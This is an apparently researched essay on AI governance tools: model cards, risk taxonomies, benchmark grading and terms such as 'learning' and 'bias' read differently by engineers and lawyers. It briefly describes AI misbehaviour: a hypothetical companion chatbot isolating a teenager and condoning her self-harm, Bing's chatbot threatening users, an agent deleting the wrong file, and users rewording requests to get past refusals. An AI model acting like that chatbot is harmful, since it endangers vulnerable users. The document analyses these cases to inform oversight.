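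An engineer who wants to reproduce or adapt a model will find the training section useful, but the bank's lawyer and the civil-rights analyst would need the sections that were usually blank. When developers did report test results, they tended to give one score for the whole test, so a reader would rarely find a row like the one for darker-skinned women.

The 100 most downloaded models had better cards: 47 percent had an evaluation section and 39 percent a limitations section. But about 89 percent of those limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production use, compared with 12 percent across all cards. A disclaimer may well be justified, but readers learn much less from it than from a failure rate.

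Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. They picked 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them, taking about 40 minutes each. They compared downloads of these models in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models that they left alone. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 47 percent. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2 percent, the same as in the comparison group.

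They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the batch of 26. This isn't very convincing, because the team uploaded the two batches only a week apart and the holiday seems to fall in the follow-up period for both. With so few models, the difference could be chance. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's success, since a good card should sometimes lead people not to use a model.

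These figures are now out of date, and the site has grown enormously. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analyzed 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and found cards for 67 percent of them. The median card had about 238 words. When developers adapt an existing model, the new card tends to be shorter than the original and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This is unfortunate because adapting a model can change how it behaves, and the original test results may no longer apply.

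In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. About 75 percent of the 500 had some safety-specific information, but it was often only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content," with no description of the tests or the conditions under which the model fails. Within this group, more popular models did not have more thorough cards. Thoroughness varied more with the developer, and Meta and Google covered more safety topics than the Chinese developer of the Qwen models.

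The largest recent count is less encouraging. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. It found documented technical limitations for 16.7 percent of them, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 percent and energy use for only 19 models. The figure for limitations is close to the one from 2022, but the methods differ too much to show that nothing has changed. The tool also found no statement of intended use for any model, although Liang and colleagues had found many, so it probably misses information that a human reader would see.

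*AI Transparency Atlas*, a 2025 study of 100 Hugging Face model cards, found evaluation metrics in more than 90 percent of them, while only 15 percent of the cards in the 2022 data had an evaluation section. Much of this gap may come from differences in method, because a percentage for "evaluation" can count every card that names a metric or only those that explain how the developer ran the test. The 2025 study also found that only about 60 percent of its cards mentioned out-of-scope uses.

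### Why companies leave harms out

Some blank sections are probably due to haste, but writing about harms also carries a risk that writing about training does not. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) held hour-long interviews with 19 people who work on AI law, regulation or advocacy, between July and October 2023. Participants first described their ideal document about an AI system. They then chose one type of existing document, such as a model card, and read a completed example while thinking aloud. Finally, they discussed how to make companies more accountable in hypothetical situations.

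The participants thought such documents were worth having, but they saw four barriers to using them to protect the public. One was that the contents suited technology companies better than the people affected by AI systems. Model cards for face recognition, for instance, focus on accuracy, though some communities object to the surveillance itself. One civil-society researcher said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." For people with this objection, higher accuracy for darker-skinned women could even make matters worse.

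Participants also suspected companies of publishing documents for their most presentable models but not for the ones that most needed outside criticism. They worried that people treat transparency as a remedy. A researcher observed that calling for transparency is politically easy because nearly everyone can agree to it, but that it's often unclear what anyone then does with the information. Participants thought companies were using these documents to shift responsibility onto users. One objected to a Microsoft document that stressed the choices its customers would make, and wanted to hear about the choices Microsoft had made.

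Participants cited legal liability as a reason for companies to show only their better models and omit harmful uses. One said companies are "really disincentivized from self disclosing these kinds of risks" because their lawyers worry about the consequences of admitting they knew of a harm. A lawyer in the study said that if a company describes a harmful use of its model, it shows that it was aware of the possibility, even if it never intended that use.

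The row that the bank's lawyer and the civil-rights analyst most want to see is also the one that could serve as evidence against the developer. A general disclaimer carries less risk and may help the company argue that users had fair warning. Concern about liability could therefore lead developers to write cards with many warnings and few specific findings. Liang and colleagues found roughly this pattern among the most popular models, but they did not study who wrote the warnings or why, so the link to liability is only a guess.

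The interviews can't establish why companies behave as they do, because the participants were outsiders stating their beliefs. But *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, reports something similar from inside the industry. It found that developers sometimes hesitate to write down ethical problems they have noticed. Some fear legal or public relations trouble if outsiders see the document. Others feel unqualified to guess at harms, or worry that listing a few would give readers a false sense of security.

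The sample also has limits. Of the 19 participants, 16 were in the United States, where litigation may be a bigger worry than elsewhere, and only six worked in law or regulation. Kawakami and colleagues did the study at Microsoft, whose documents were among those discussed. Some people refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, and the researchers think this may have made the sample unusually sympathetic to the industry's efforts. If so, the wider field may be even more critical than the participants were.

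Several participants wanted companies to have a safe way to share documents about unfinished models, so that outsiders could point out problems before release. This would address the incentive to withhold information more directly than adding another section to the card, since a developer that fears the consequences of an honest answer can leave the new section blank too.

### What each group wants and what it finds

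A survey that ran from October 2025 to April 2026 suggests that engineers and governance professionals mostly want the same things from transparency, at least in their broad aims. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 who work in or advise on AI policy. When asked what matters most when they use AI tools, all three groups most often chose accuracy and the protection of personal data.

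Every group rated all 13 transparency features in the survey as important, and the groups' average ratings were almost the same. But builders were more interested than ordinary users in understanding how a system works, and policymakers cared more than the others about knowing whether AI had produced something. Policymakers also gave higher ratings to independent audits and information about training data.

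The three groups differed much more in what they thought they were getting. Smith and colleagues scored importance and perceived availability from 0 to 100 and found an average gap of about 35 points for ordinary users and roughly 20 for builders and policymakers. Only 28 percent of ordinary users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 percent of builders and 49 percent of policymakers.

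Awareness of the documents followed the same pattern:

| | Builders | Policymakers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of model cards | 76% | 70% | 32% |
| Aware of system cards | 73% | 68% | 29% |

Ordinary users who did know about system cards also rated them less useful than builders did, giving them 69 out of 100 compared with 80. The main divide in this survey is therefore between the public and the two professional groups, who look rather similar.

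That is good news for cooperation between engineers and governance professionals, but the survey is a weak test of how they would use a card at work. People can easily agree that AI should be accurate and protect privacy, yet disagree about the harder questions of how many errors are acceptable and who should be liable for them. Smith and colleagues also found that people's priorities depend on what they are doing. When builders moved from judging a chatbot's answer to choosing a model for a product, the share who picked at least one governance-related feature, such as an audit, rose from 56 to 77 percent. The survey asked policymakers only to judge a chatbot's answer, so it couldn't show what they would want when enforcing a rule.

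The researchers found most of the policymakers through personal contacts, so the share who knew about model cards, 70 percent, may be higher than among policymakers in general. The gap scores also depend on what people believed was available, and many didn't know. For example, 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether their AI tool had been independently audited. Smith and colleagues excluded these answers when they calculated availability.

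Smith and colleagues asked individual builders what they valued, while the participants in the interviews by Kawakami and colleagues were talking about companies when they said that their own goals conflicted with the industry's. The two findings may therefore both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. An engineer may want to publish a bad result and still lose the argument with the legal department. If this is the usual problem, explaining the two professions to each other will help less than changing what a company risks by being honest about bad results.

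Ordinary users might benefit more from a different presentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a system that combines test results from many sources into one record, with separate views for researchers and other readers. It also shows whether scores are comparable and whether enough information exists to reproduce them. Its developers have applied it to 5,816 models. The system could make conflicting claims easier to spot, though it will not reveal tests that a company did not disclose.

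### What a card can still do

Winecoff and Bogen make a more favorable case for cards and similar documents. They reviewed 37 proposed formats and 21 studies of how such documents work in practice. One benefit they consider is that writing one may make a team think about harms it would otherwise have overlooked, even if outsiders don't read every line. A developer who has to fill in a table of results by group must first run the test, and may then fix the model before anyone else sees the results.

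The evidence for this is mixed. In one study, 23 practitioners reviewed a dataset and a plan for using it, and some also received documentation about the data. Those with documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems without prompting. The others often recognized the same problems when the researcher pressed them, and both groups struggled to work out what to do. Other studies found that developers copied text from earlier projects' documents, which presumably involves very little reflection. Only eight of the 37 proposed formats came with any evidence from trying them out.

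Winecoff and Bogen also describe documentation as a starting point for conversation. Practitioners often skim a document and then meet with the people who wrote it. Prompting such a meeting may be the most realistic use of a model card. The bank's lawyer doesn't need to understand the whole card if the row for darker-skinned women prompts a call with the developer that includes an engineer. Winecoff and Bogen note that a document used this way can be a boundary object.

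Inside a company, a lawyer with questions about a model can usually find the team that built it. A small business that downloads a model from Hugging Face may have no contact with the developer and has to rely on the card, even for uses the developer may not have foreseen. Non-technical readers also struggle to understand model documentation, even when it is simplified. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, a significant share of them could not correctly identify what the model was for.

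A reader who finds a problem may have no way to act on it. Whoever shares a model on Hugging Face normally writes its card. The site can store successive versions, so a reader may be able to see what has changed, but this doesn't oblige the developer to correct anything. The law requires some developers to disclose safety information, but according to Chae and colleagues, the European and Californian rules mainly cover models above a very high threshold of computing power.

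The card doesn't bind users either. A developer can write that a model is not for medical advice but release it under a standard open-source license that lets people use it for anything. Chae and colleagues found that 61 percent of the 500 most popular models had such permissive licenses, and only 21 percent came with an acceptable use policy, a list of prohibited uses. They want developers to combine better cards with standard use policies and licenses that make those policies enforceable. Enforcement would still be difficult, because a developer usually can't see what people do with a model once they download it.

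## Risk taxonomies

A model card has a heading for ethical considerations, but the developer has to decide which harms to consider. A risk taxonomy provides a list to start from. An engineer can take an entry such as "self-harm," write a thousand test questions for it and count the unacceptable answers. A governance professional can put the same entry into a law or a contract, or use it to decide what an agency should work on first. The engineer needs each category defined precisely enough to sort answers the same way every time, while a regulator may prefer wording broad enough to cover harms nobody has seen yet.

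If a risk taxonomy leaves out a harm, engineers might not test for it and governance professionals might not require anyone to address it, so it matters who writes the taxonomy.

### Four lists

The largest list is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere compiled from other people's taxonomies. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) still gave the same total in October 2026. The total counts entries, so a risk that appears in several frameworks may be counted more than once. The last major expansion added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

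The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a much shorter list, with 12 risk categories. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, July 2024), a "profile" for generative AI that accompanies the agency's general guidance on AI risk. *NIST AI 600-1* (Leung, 2026), a guide for financial firms, described the profile as still active in April 2026.

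MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, also has 12 categories, but it wrote them for a test called AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which grades chatbots on how well they resist requests for harmful content. The underlying standard had reached version 1.4 by October 2026 and kept the 12 hazard categories, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026).

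The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the shortest list. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the experts describe the code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most advanced models.

| Taxonomy | Main purpose | Structure | Current size |
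|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Collect and compare what others have written about AI risks | Sorts each risk by cause and by domain | 1,725 risks in 7 domains and 24 subdomains |
| NIST generative AI profile | Help organizations manage risks voluntarily | Links each risk to suggested actions | 12 risks |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Test and grade chatbots | Groups hazards as physical, nonphysical or dependent on context | 12 hazards |
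| EU code of practice | Show developers of the most advanced models how to comply with the law | Combines broad types of risk with a few that companies must always assess | 5 types and 4 specified risks |

### What the categories hide

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star studied the categories people have used for diseases, nurses' work and race in apartheid South Africa. Ideally, a classification follows consistent rules, its categories do not overlap, and it has a place for everything. Bowker and Star found no working classification that met these conditions. Somebody always has to decide which distinctions are worth making, and people who use the categories for long enough tend to forget that anybody decided. These decisions can both help and harm the people they concern. When nurses classified their own tasks, they drew attention to work that hospital administrators had overlooked,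 but they also made themselves easier to monitor.

Cases that do not fit a taxonomy's categories end up in "other," which groups very different risks together. MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts each risk by who causes it (a human or an AI system), whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. In the April 2025 edition, which had 1,612 risks, "other" made up 20 percent of the entries for cause, 31 percent for intent and 25 percent for timing. The coders used "other" both when a source document was unclear and when a risk fit both options. A danger that starts in training and gets worse after release is therefore in the same category as one with no stated timing.

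Many risks belong to more than one domain, but the coders put each risk only in the most relevant one. The domain totals therefore count each risk once, but they don't show the overlaps.

A taxonomy can also include a harm that nobody tests for. In December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a taxonomy developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies, along with a "Safety Index" that scores models on part of it. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index covers self-harm content but leaves sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) and manipulative design for later. The firm chose to begin with harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out those where the right response is a matter of judgment. That is a sensible way to start a benchmark, and the firm is open about it, but a buyer who sees only a safety score will probably not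 know that it leaves out the harms that are harder to judge.

### A companion chatbot in four taxonomies

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks every night for months to a companion chatbot that plays a character. The chatbot tells her that nobody else understands her and discourages her from confiding in her parents. One evening she writes that she wants to hurt herself, and it replies, in character, that it would understand if she did. She injures herself that night.

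This case is invented, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a real one from 2024, in which a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a character on Character.AI.

Two subdomains in the MIT repository fit the girl's case, but the coders' rule would allow only one. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* puts content that encourages harmful action under "exposure to toxic content" and emotional dependence on an AI system under "overreliance and unsafe use." The cause is just as hard to settle. It is the AI system if the fatal step was the reply, and a human if it was the company's decision to offer such a product to teenagers. The intent is also arguable, because the company may have wanted users to become attached without wanting anyone to get hurt. The coders followed the wording of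 each document, so they could classify two accounts of the same events differently.

Neither placement implies a test or a duty. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticizes the repository for not showing how to measure any of its risks, though it concedes that the repository was never meant to. Readers can still check each entry against its source, because the entry includes quotations and page numbers. Anyone may also copy the database and sort it differently.

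NIST's profile also splits the case, putting recommendations to self-harm under "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and emotional entanglement with an AI system under "human-AI configuration." An organization can use both categories, which helps here because the reply and the months of attachment need different remedies. But the profile has no separate category for children, and the actions it lists for each risk, such as testing before release and disclosing incidents, are voluntary for the chatbot's maker unless a contract or law requires it to follow the profile.

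AILuminate seems to have the most obvious place for the case, a hazard called "suicide and self-harm." A response violates the standard if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in the official test and another 1,000 in a practice set. The engineer gets a count of violating responses, which is graded against a reference system's count. If the reference system gave 20 violating responses to the self-harm prompts, a model that gave between 10 and 30 would be "Good." To earn "Excellent," a model must violate the standard in fewer than 0.1 percent of its responses, which means none in a set of 1,000.

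The girl's chatbot might do well on this test. The tester sends one prompt, records one response and starts again, so the test doesn't reproduce months of growing attachment. The prompts imitate users who ask for harmful material, either plainly or with a simple pretext, but the girl did not ask for anything. It is unclear whether "I would understand" endorses self-harm, and under the guidance, raters lean toward treating truly ambiguous responses as benign. Finally, characters in a story may say things that a chatbot may not say to a user. That exception makes sense for a scene about bank robbers, but a companion chatbot always speaks to the user in character.

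Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test for the cumulative effects of repeated conversations, and MLCommons's general chat benchmark still excludes hazards that need longer interactions. Jiao and colleagues argue that a relationship like the boy's can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. They want developers to evaluate whole sessions, give guardians some visibility and make it mandatory to escalate signs of self-harm.

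The EU code has no specific category for the girl's injury. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest, but the code covers influence on a large scale, so one child's injury would not qualify by itself.

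Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. If thousands of teenagers became dependent on the same model in this way, its developer might have to treat that as a risk to public health. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that analyzed the code, the developer would then have to develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, estimate its likelihood and severity, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These are the strongest obligations in any of the four taxonomies, but they begin only if the developer identifies the risk. They also apply to the company behind the underlying model, which may not be the company that owns the companion app.

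### How consistently people use the categories

A shared taxonomy is less useful if two people classify the same case differently. Jiao and colleagues tested for this with 150 of the 1,331 child-related AI incidents they studied. Two team members classified each incident separately, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones.

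The coders disagreed most about whether a use was improper or malicious, and about whether a company had broken a rule or only violated the norms of the setting. These distinctions matter a great deal to a lawyer because they affect who is liable. An engineer who only wants to know which harms are common can probably accept the disagreement.

*ATBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Three graduate students in computer science each labeled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7 percent of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67.3 percent for how the agent failed. These percentages are not corrected for chance, so they are not comparable with the alphas. The best AI model scored only 16.5 percent on the type of failure, which is a reason to be cautious about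 having models assign the labels.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports much better agreement. Two researchers sorted summaries of AI's negative impacts into 16 categories taken from government and company policies, and reached an alpha of 0.97. But both co-wrote the paper, and broad categories are easier to agree on than narrow ones, such as the 314 risk types in the full taxonomy. None of these studies compared engineers with governance professionals, who might well disagree more than two colleagues do.

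Some classifications are published without a measure of how well people agree on them. A single person coded each risk in the MIT repository, consulting the team where necessary. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used an AI model to classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This filters out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

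Agreeing on a harm's category also does not settle how much the harm matters. In the evaluation of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts developers to think about harms, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, three raters per harm. On a scale where 0 is again the level of chance, their average agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. An agency setting priorities depends mostly on these two judgments, which a taxonomy does not provide.

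### How well the taxonomies fit together

If risk frameworks listed the same risks, an engineer's test for one framework could serve as evidence for another, but the lists overlap less than their similar wording suggests. The average framework in the April 2025 edition of the MIT repository mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most comprehensive one mentioned 19. Slattery and colleagues point out that the same word may also describe different problems in different frameworks.

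*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes an attempt to combine nine safety datasets, each with its own labels. Converting the old labels to a common list caused mismatches, so the researchers relabeled the conversations. Three AI models judged each conversation, and the researchers accepted the result only when all three agreed on whether it was unsafe and on every category it violated. This settled 20,133 conversations, and human annotators handled the disputed ones.

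The same team merged "hate speech" with "discrimination" because the two often occurred together. That is fine for a filter, which only has to block the text, but a lawyer needs to distinguish them because an employer can discriminate without saying anything hateful.

Other groups link the lists instead of merging them. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) stores several taxonomies, including NIST's and MIT's, in one database and records how their entries relate. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) connects NIST's profile, item by item, to a catalog of security controls that companies may already use. These links save compliance teams a lot of reading, but someone still has to judge whether two entries mean the same thing. Agreement on a single list does not seem close. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), several leading laboratories now use the MLCommons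 categories as a reference point, while other organizations keep their own definitions.

### Whether vague categories help

Jiao and colleagues note that public debate about AI often divides people worried about future catastrophes from those worried about current harms. One argument for vague categories is that both camps can use the same list without agreeing on which risks are worse. In the April 2025 edition of the MIT repository, 7 percent of the entries concerned AI systems pursuing their own goals and 6 percent concerned unfair discrimination. Shared categories can also connect the two professions. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with CSET that sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover, among other things. A safety researcher and a civil-rights lawyer could both use the results to look for risks that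 lawmakers have neglected.

The opposing worry is that each camp will see only confirmation of its own priorities. A user can filter the MIT database by domain and never see the rest. The welfare and rights of AI systems account for less than 1 percent of the entries. Slattery and colleagues present this as a sign that the subject is underexplored, but a skeptic could take it to mean that experts don't consider it important. Neither conclusion follows, because the percentages show how often people have listed a risk, not how likely or serious it is.

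NIST's list is also easy to read selectively. Leung picks three of its 12 categories as immediate priorities for financial firms: false statements by chatbots, harmful bias, and reliance on outside suppliers. These are reasonable choices for a bank, which could face legal claims over all three. But the maker of a companion chatbot could just as easily skip the category about emotional entanglement.

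There is little direct evidence for either view, because the available studies measure whether people sort cases consistently, not whether a shared list changes what anyone works on. I could only base a guess on the chatbot example, where vagueness seems harmless at one stage and dangerous at another.

A vague category does little harm while people are deciding which risks to list, but it becomes a problem when somebody reports a result under that category's name.

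Suppose the chatbot's maker tells a school that its product earned a grade of "Very Good" for suicide and self-harm. An engineer who knows the benchmark would understand the grade covers single replies to strangers, but the school would probably assume it covers teenagers who use the product every day. This misunderstanding could easily happen because MLCommons (2026) encourages organizations to use its benchmarks and risk labels when they assess vendors.

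Publishing the exact rule behind a category would help. In version 1.4 of the AILuminate standard, raters score how far a response legitimizes or enables harm, and a separate document sets out which scores count as violations. A school's adviser could read both and ask what happens in the hundredth conversation. The adviser could not fully repeat the official test, because MLCommons keeps its prompts and the details of its automated graders secret to stop developers from tailoring their models to them. Anyone could in principle help change the standard by joining the working group that wrote it, but most of the group's members are researchers and engineers.

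## Words that engineers and lawyers use differently

People can misread a shared word, just as a school can misread a grade of "Very Good" for suicide and self-harm as "safe for teenagers." In safety testing, engineers often use "compliance" to mean the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. A lawyer might think a compliance rate of 95 percent is a good result, when it means that the model carried out 95 percent of the harmful requests.

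Somebody would probably clear up that confusion within minutes, because the two meanings are nearly opposite. A misunderstanding is more likely to last when both professions use a word in sentences that sound right to everyone.

### Words from psychology

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that rules for AI agents are full of such words. Lasser-Chere is a developmental psychologist, and Akidau and Millstone work at Redpanda, which builds data infrastructure for agents. Psychologists and organizational researchers use "learning," "values," "compliance" and "trust" to describe people, who have bodies, histories and inner lives. When a policy writer applies the same words to an agent, assumptions about people come with them.

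"Learning" is the clearest example. Lasser-Chere and colleagues accept the word for training, because training changes a model's weights. But they point out that a deployed agent's weights are fixed, and that people easily go from saying a model learned something in training to saying it learns from each conversation.

Suppose an insurance company's AI agent deletes the wrong file. An employee corrects it, and it replies with an apology and a promise to be more careful. The manager writes in the incident report that the agent has learned from its mistake, and the compliance officer closes the case. Closing it might be reasonable if the agent were a new employee. But if the agent starts its next session with no record of the conversation, it is just as likely to delete the wrong file again. Some agents can retrieve stored notes from earlier sessions, which might help, so the officer needs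 to ask an engineer what has changed.

"Trust" causes a similar problem. A manager may give an employee more authority after a good year because it revealed something about the employee's character. But Lasser-Chere and colleagues think an agent's record justifies confidence only under conditions like those that produced it. "Values" suggests convictions that hold under pressure, whereas a user can often get around a model's refusals by rewording the request. And a document that makes the agent "accountable" for a decision may leave no human accountable, so Lasser-Chere and colleagues want companies to trace every output to a named person.

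They argue that an agent's behavior is not reliable evidence of whatever the same behavior would indicate in a person. None of this depends on whether AI systems have inner lives, and they take no position on that question.

The paper's opening example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft explained that long conversations could leave the model "confused." It limited their length, made the chatbot end conversations in which users mentioned feelings, and added a choice of tones. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think the word "confused" made technical remedies, such as a separate filter on the model's output, harder to see. They concede that limiting length makes sense whatever the problem is called, and that they can't show different words would have led to different engineering. The paper is a conceptual analysis with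 no experiments.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Lasser-Chere and colleagues turned their argument into six questions to ask of any document about AI agents, and applied them to the EU AI Act. Article 5 bans certain systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They argue that this wording attributes intent to the system and could lead investigators to look for what the system meant to do instead of who configured it. Article 14 requires human overseers to "properly understand" a system's capacities and limitations, as one might understand a colleague's. Article 15 requires systems to "perform consistently" throughout their "lifecycle," which they read as a description of character. A company might meet that requirement by showing that its system behaved steadily in the past, without monitoring for conditions in which the behavior would change.

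Lasser-Chere and colleagues also object to the term "emotion recognition." They say the systems it describes sort images and sounds into categories that people have labeled as emotions. The Act defines these systems by their purpose of "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions," even though its preamble expresses serious doubts about the science behind them.

This last objection seems the strongest, because anyone who hears that software recognizes anger will assume there was anger to recognize. The others are less convincing. Article 5 bans selling, installing or using such a system, so the duty falls on people and companies. The ban also covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a lawyer would have little reason to look for the machine's intentions. Engineers speak of the lifecycle of batteries without implying that batteries are alive. Article 15 mentions systems that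 "continue to learn" after release, but "learn" fits these systems best because they do change.

In the United States, NIST built its general AI Risk Management Framework around "trustworthy AI." Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry that this phrase encourages a one-time judgment of character instead of continuous checks. But the framework divides trustworthiness into properties such as safety, security and reliability, and calls for organizations to keep monitoring them. An executive who read only the title page might still think a one-time judgment is enough, but the paper has no evidence that anyone has made this mistake.

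### When a hidden difference does harm

Lasser-Chere and colleagues call this kind of vocabulary a "counterfeit boundary object," meaning that each group wrongly believes the other reads the term as it does. In their account, groups that share a genuine boundary object know that they read it differently.

But in Star and Griesemer's account, nobody had to know about the difference. A trapper could sell Grinnell a skin without wondering what "habitat" meant to a biologist. Galison's trading partners could misunderstand each other even more, since they could disagree about the exchange itself, as the Colombian shopkeeper and the owner of the baptized peso note did.

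Lasser-Chere and colleagues also distinguish their idea from the trading zone. They say that each group in a trading zone develops its own local meaning for a shared word, while psychological terms come from another field with their old assumptions attached. That distinction is hard to maintain because trading partners borrow words all the time, and most of the radar pidgin's vocabulary came from the physicists.

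So a hidden difference in meaning is often harmless, but harm becomes likely when someone acts on a part of the meaning that the other side does not share and nothing reveals the mistake in time. The insurance company's compliance officer closed a case because of a meaning of "learned" that an engineer would have rejected, and may discover the mistake only when the agent deletes another file.

"Counterfeit boundary object" is a useful name for that narrower problem, but exposing the difference may not be enough to fix it. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction, gives the example of "resilience" in sustainability studies. The word failed to coordinate research communities because their understandings of it did not overlap enough.

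### Two meanings of "bias"

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose applicants for interviews, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. The numbers are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 120 |
| Unqualified but selected | 60 | 80 |
| **Selection rate** | **30%** | **20%** |
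| Qualified applicants rejected | 40% | 40% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 10% |

An engineer might look at the last two rows and see that the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. This satisfies a standard definition of fairness called equalized odds, so the engineer could honestly report that the tool shows no bias.

An employment lawyer would probably start by dividing the lower selection rate, 20 percent, by the higher one, 30 percent, which gives 0.67. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to select 240 people from group B, 40 more than it did.

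Both calculations are correct. They differ because group A has twice as many qualified applicants, so a tool with the same error rates for both groups will select more people from group A. Someone in group A could also complain that the tool favors group B, because 60 percent of those selected from group B are qualified, compared with 80 percent from group A.

Engineers don't all use the same definition either. Some compare selection rates, as the lawyer does, and one of their definitions, demographic parity, is stricter than the guideline. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that demographic parity requires the ratio of selection rates to be exactly one.

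The lawyer should ask how the engineer knows who is qualified. If the engineer relies on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then equal error rates show only that the tool agrees with the managers equally often for both groups. The engineer should ask whether the gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a million. With ten applicants in each group, three selected from one and two from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but selecting one more from the second group would close the gap.

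A low ratio alone does not decide a lawsuit. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the diploma requirement would have been legal if the company had shown it was necessary for success on the job.

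The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case today. First, the worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

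The lawyer needs the engineer for the last step, which is to find out whether another version of the tool would choose equally good candidates with a smaller gap. The engineer also needs the lawyer to explain which fixes are legal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex, which rules out the obvious technical fix of lowering the passing score for group B.

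### How a guideline became a metric

The lawyer and engineer in this example might notice their disagreement because they calculated different things, but they could more easily miss it if the engineer's software used the lawyer's words. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) show how this happened with the term "disparate impact". In US law, it can mean a body of discrimination law or a finding that someone has violated it. In 2015, computer scientists also gave that name to a metric based on the four-fifths guideline.

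Under the original guideline, a low ratio will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence." The metric defines disparate impact as a low ratio, and it applies to any yes-or-no decision, not just employment. The metric compares a group with the majority, while the guideline compares it with whichever group has the highest selection rate. If group B were the majority in the example, the metric would give 30 divided by 20, or 1.5, and flag nothing.

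Watkins and colleagues also point out that the result depends on which outcome the engineer counts. The tool rejects 70 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.875, which looks acceptable even though the applicants and decisions have not changed.

Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths ratio, according to Watkins and colleagues. If a large employer selected 30 percent of 10,000 applicants from one group and 27 percent of 10,000 from another, the ratio would be 0.9, but the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance. An engineer who reported "no disparate impact" based on that ratio could give the employer false confidence.

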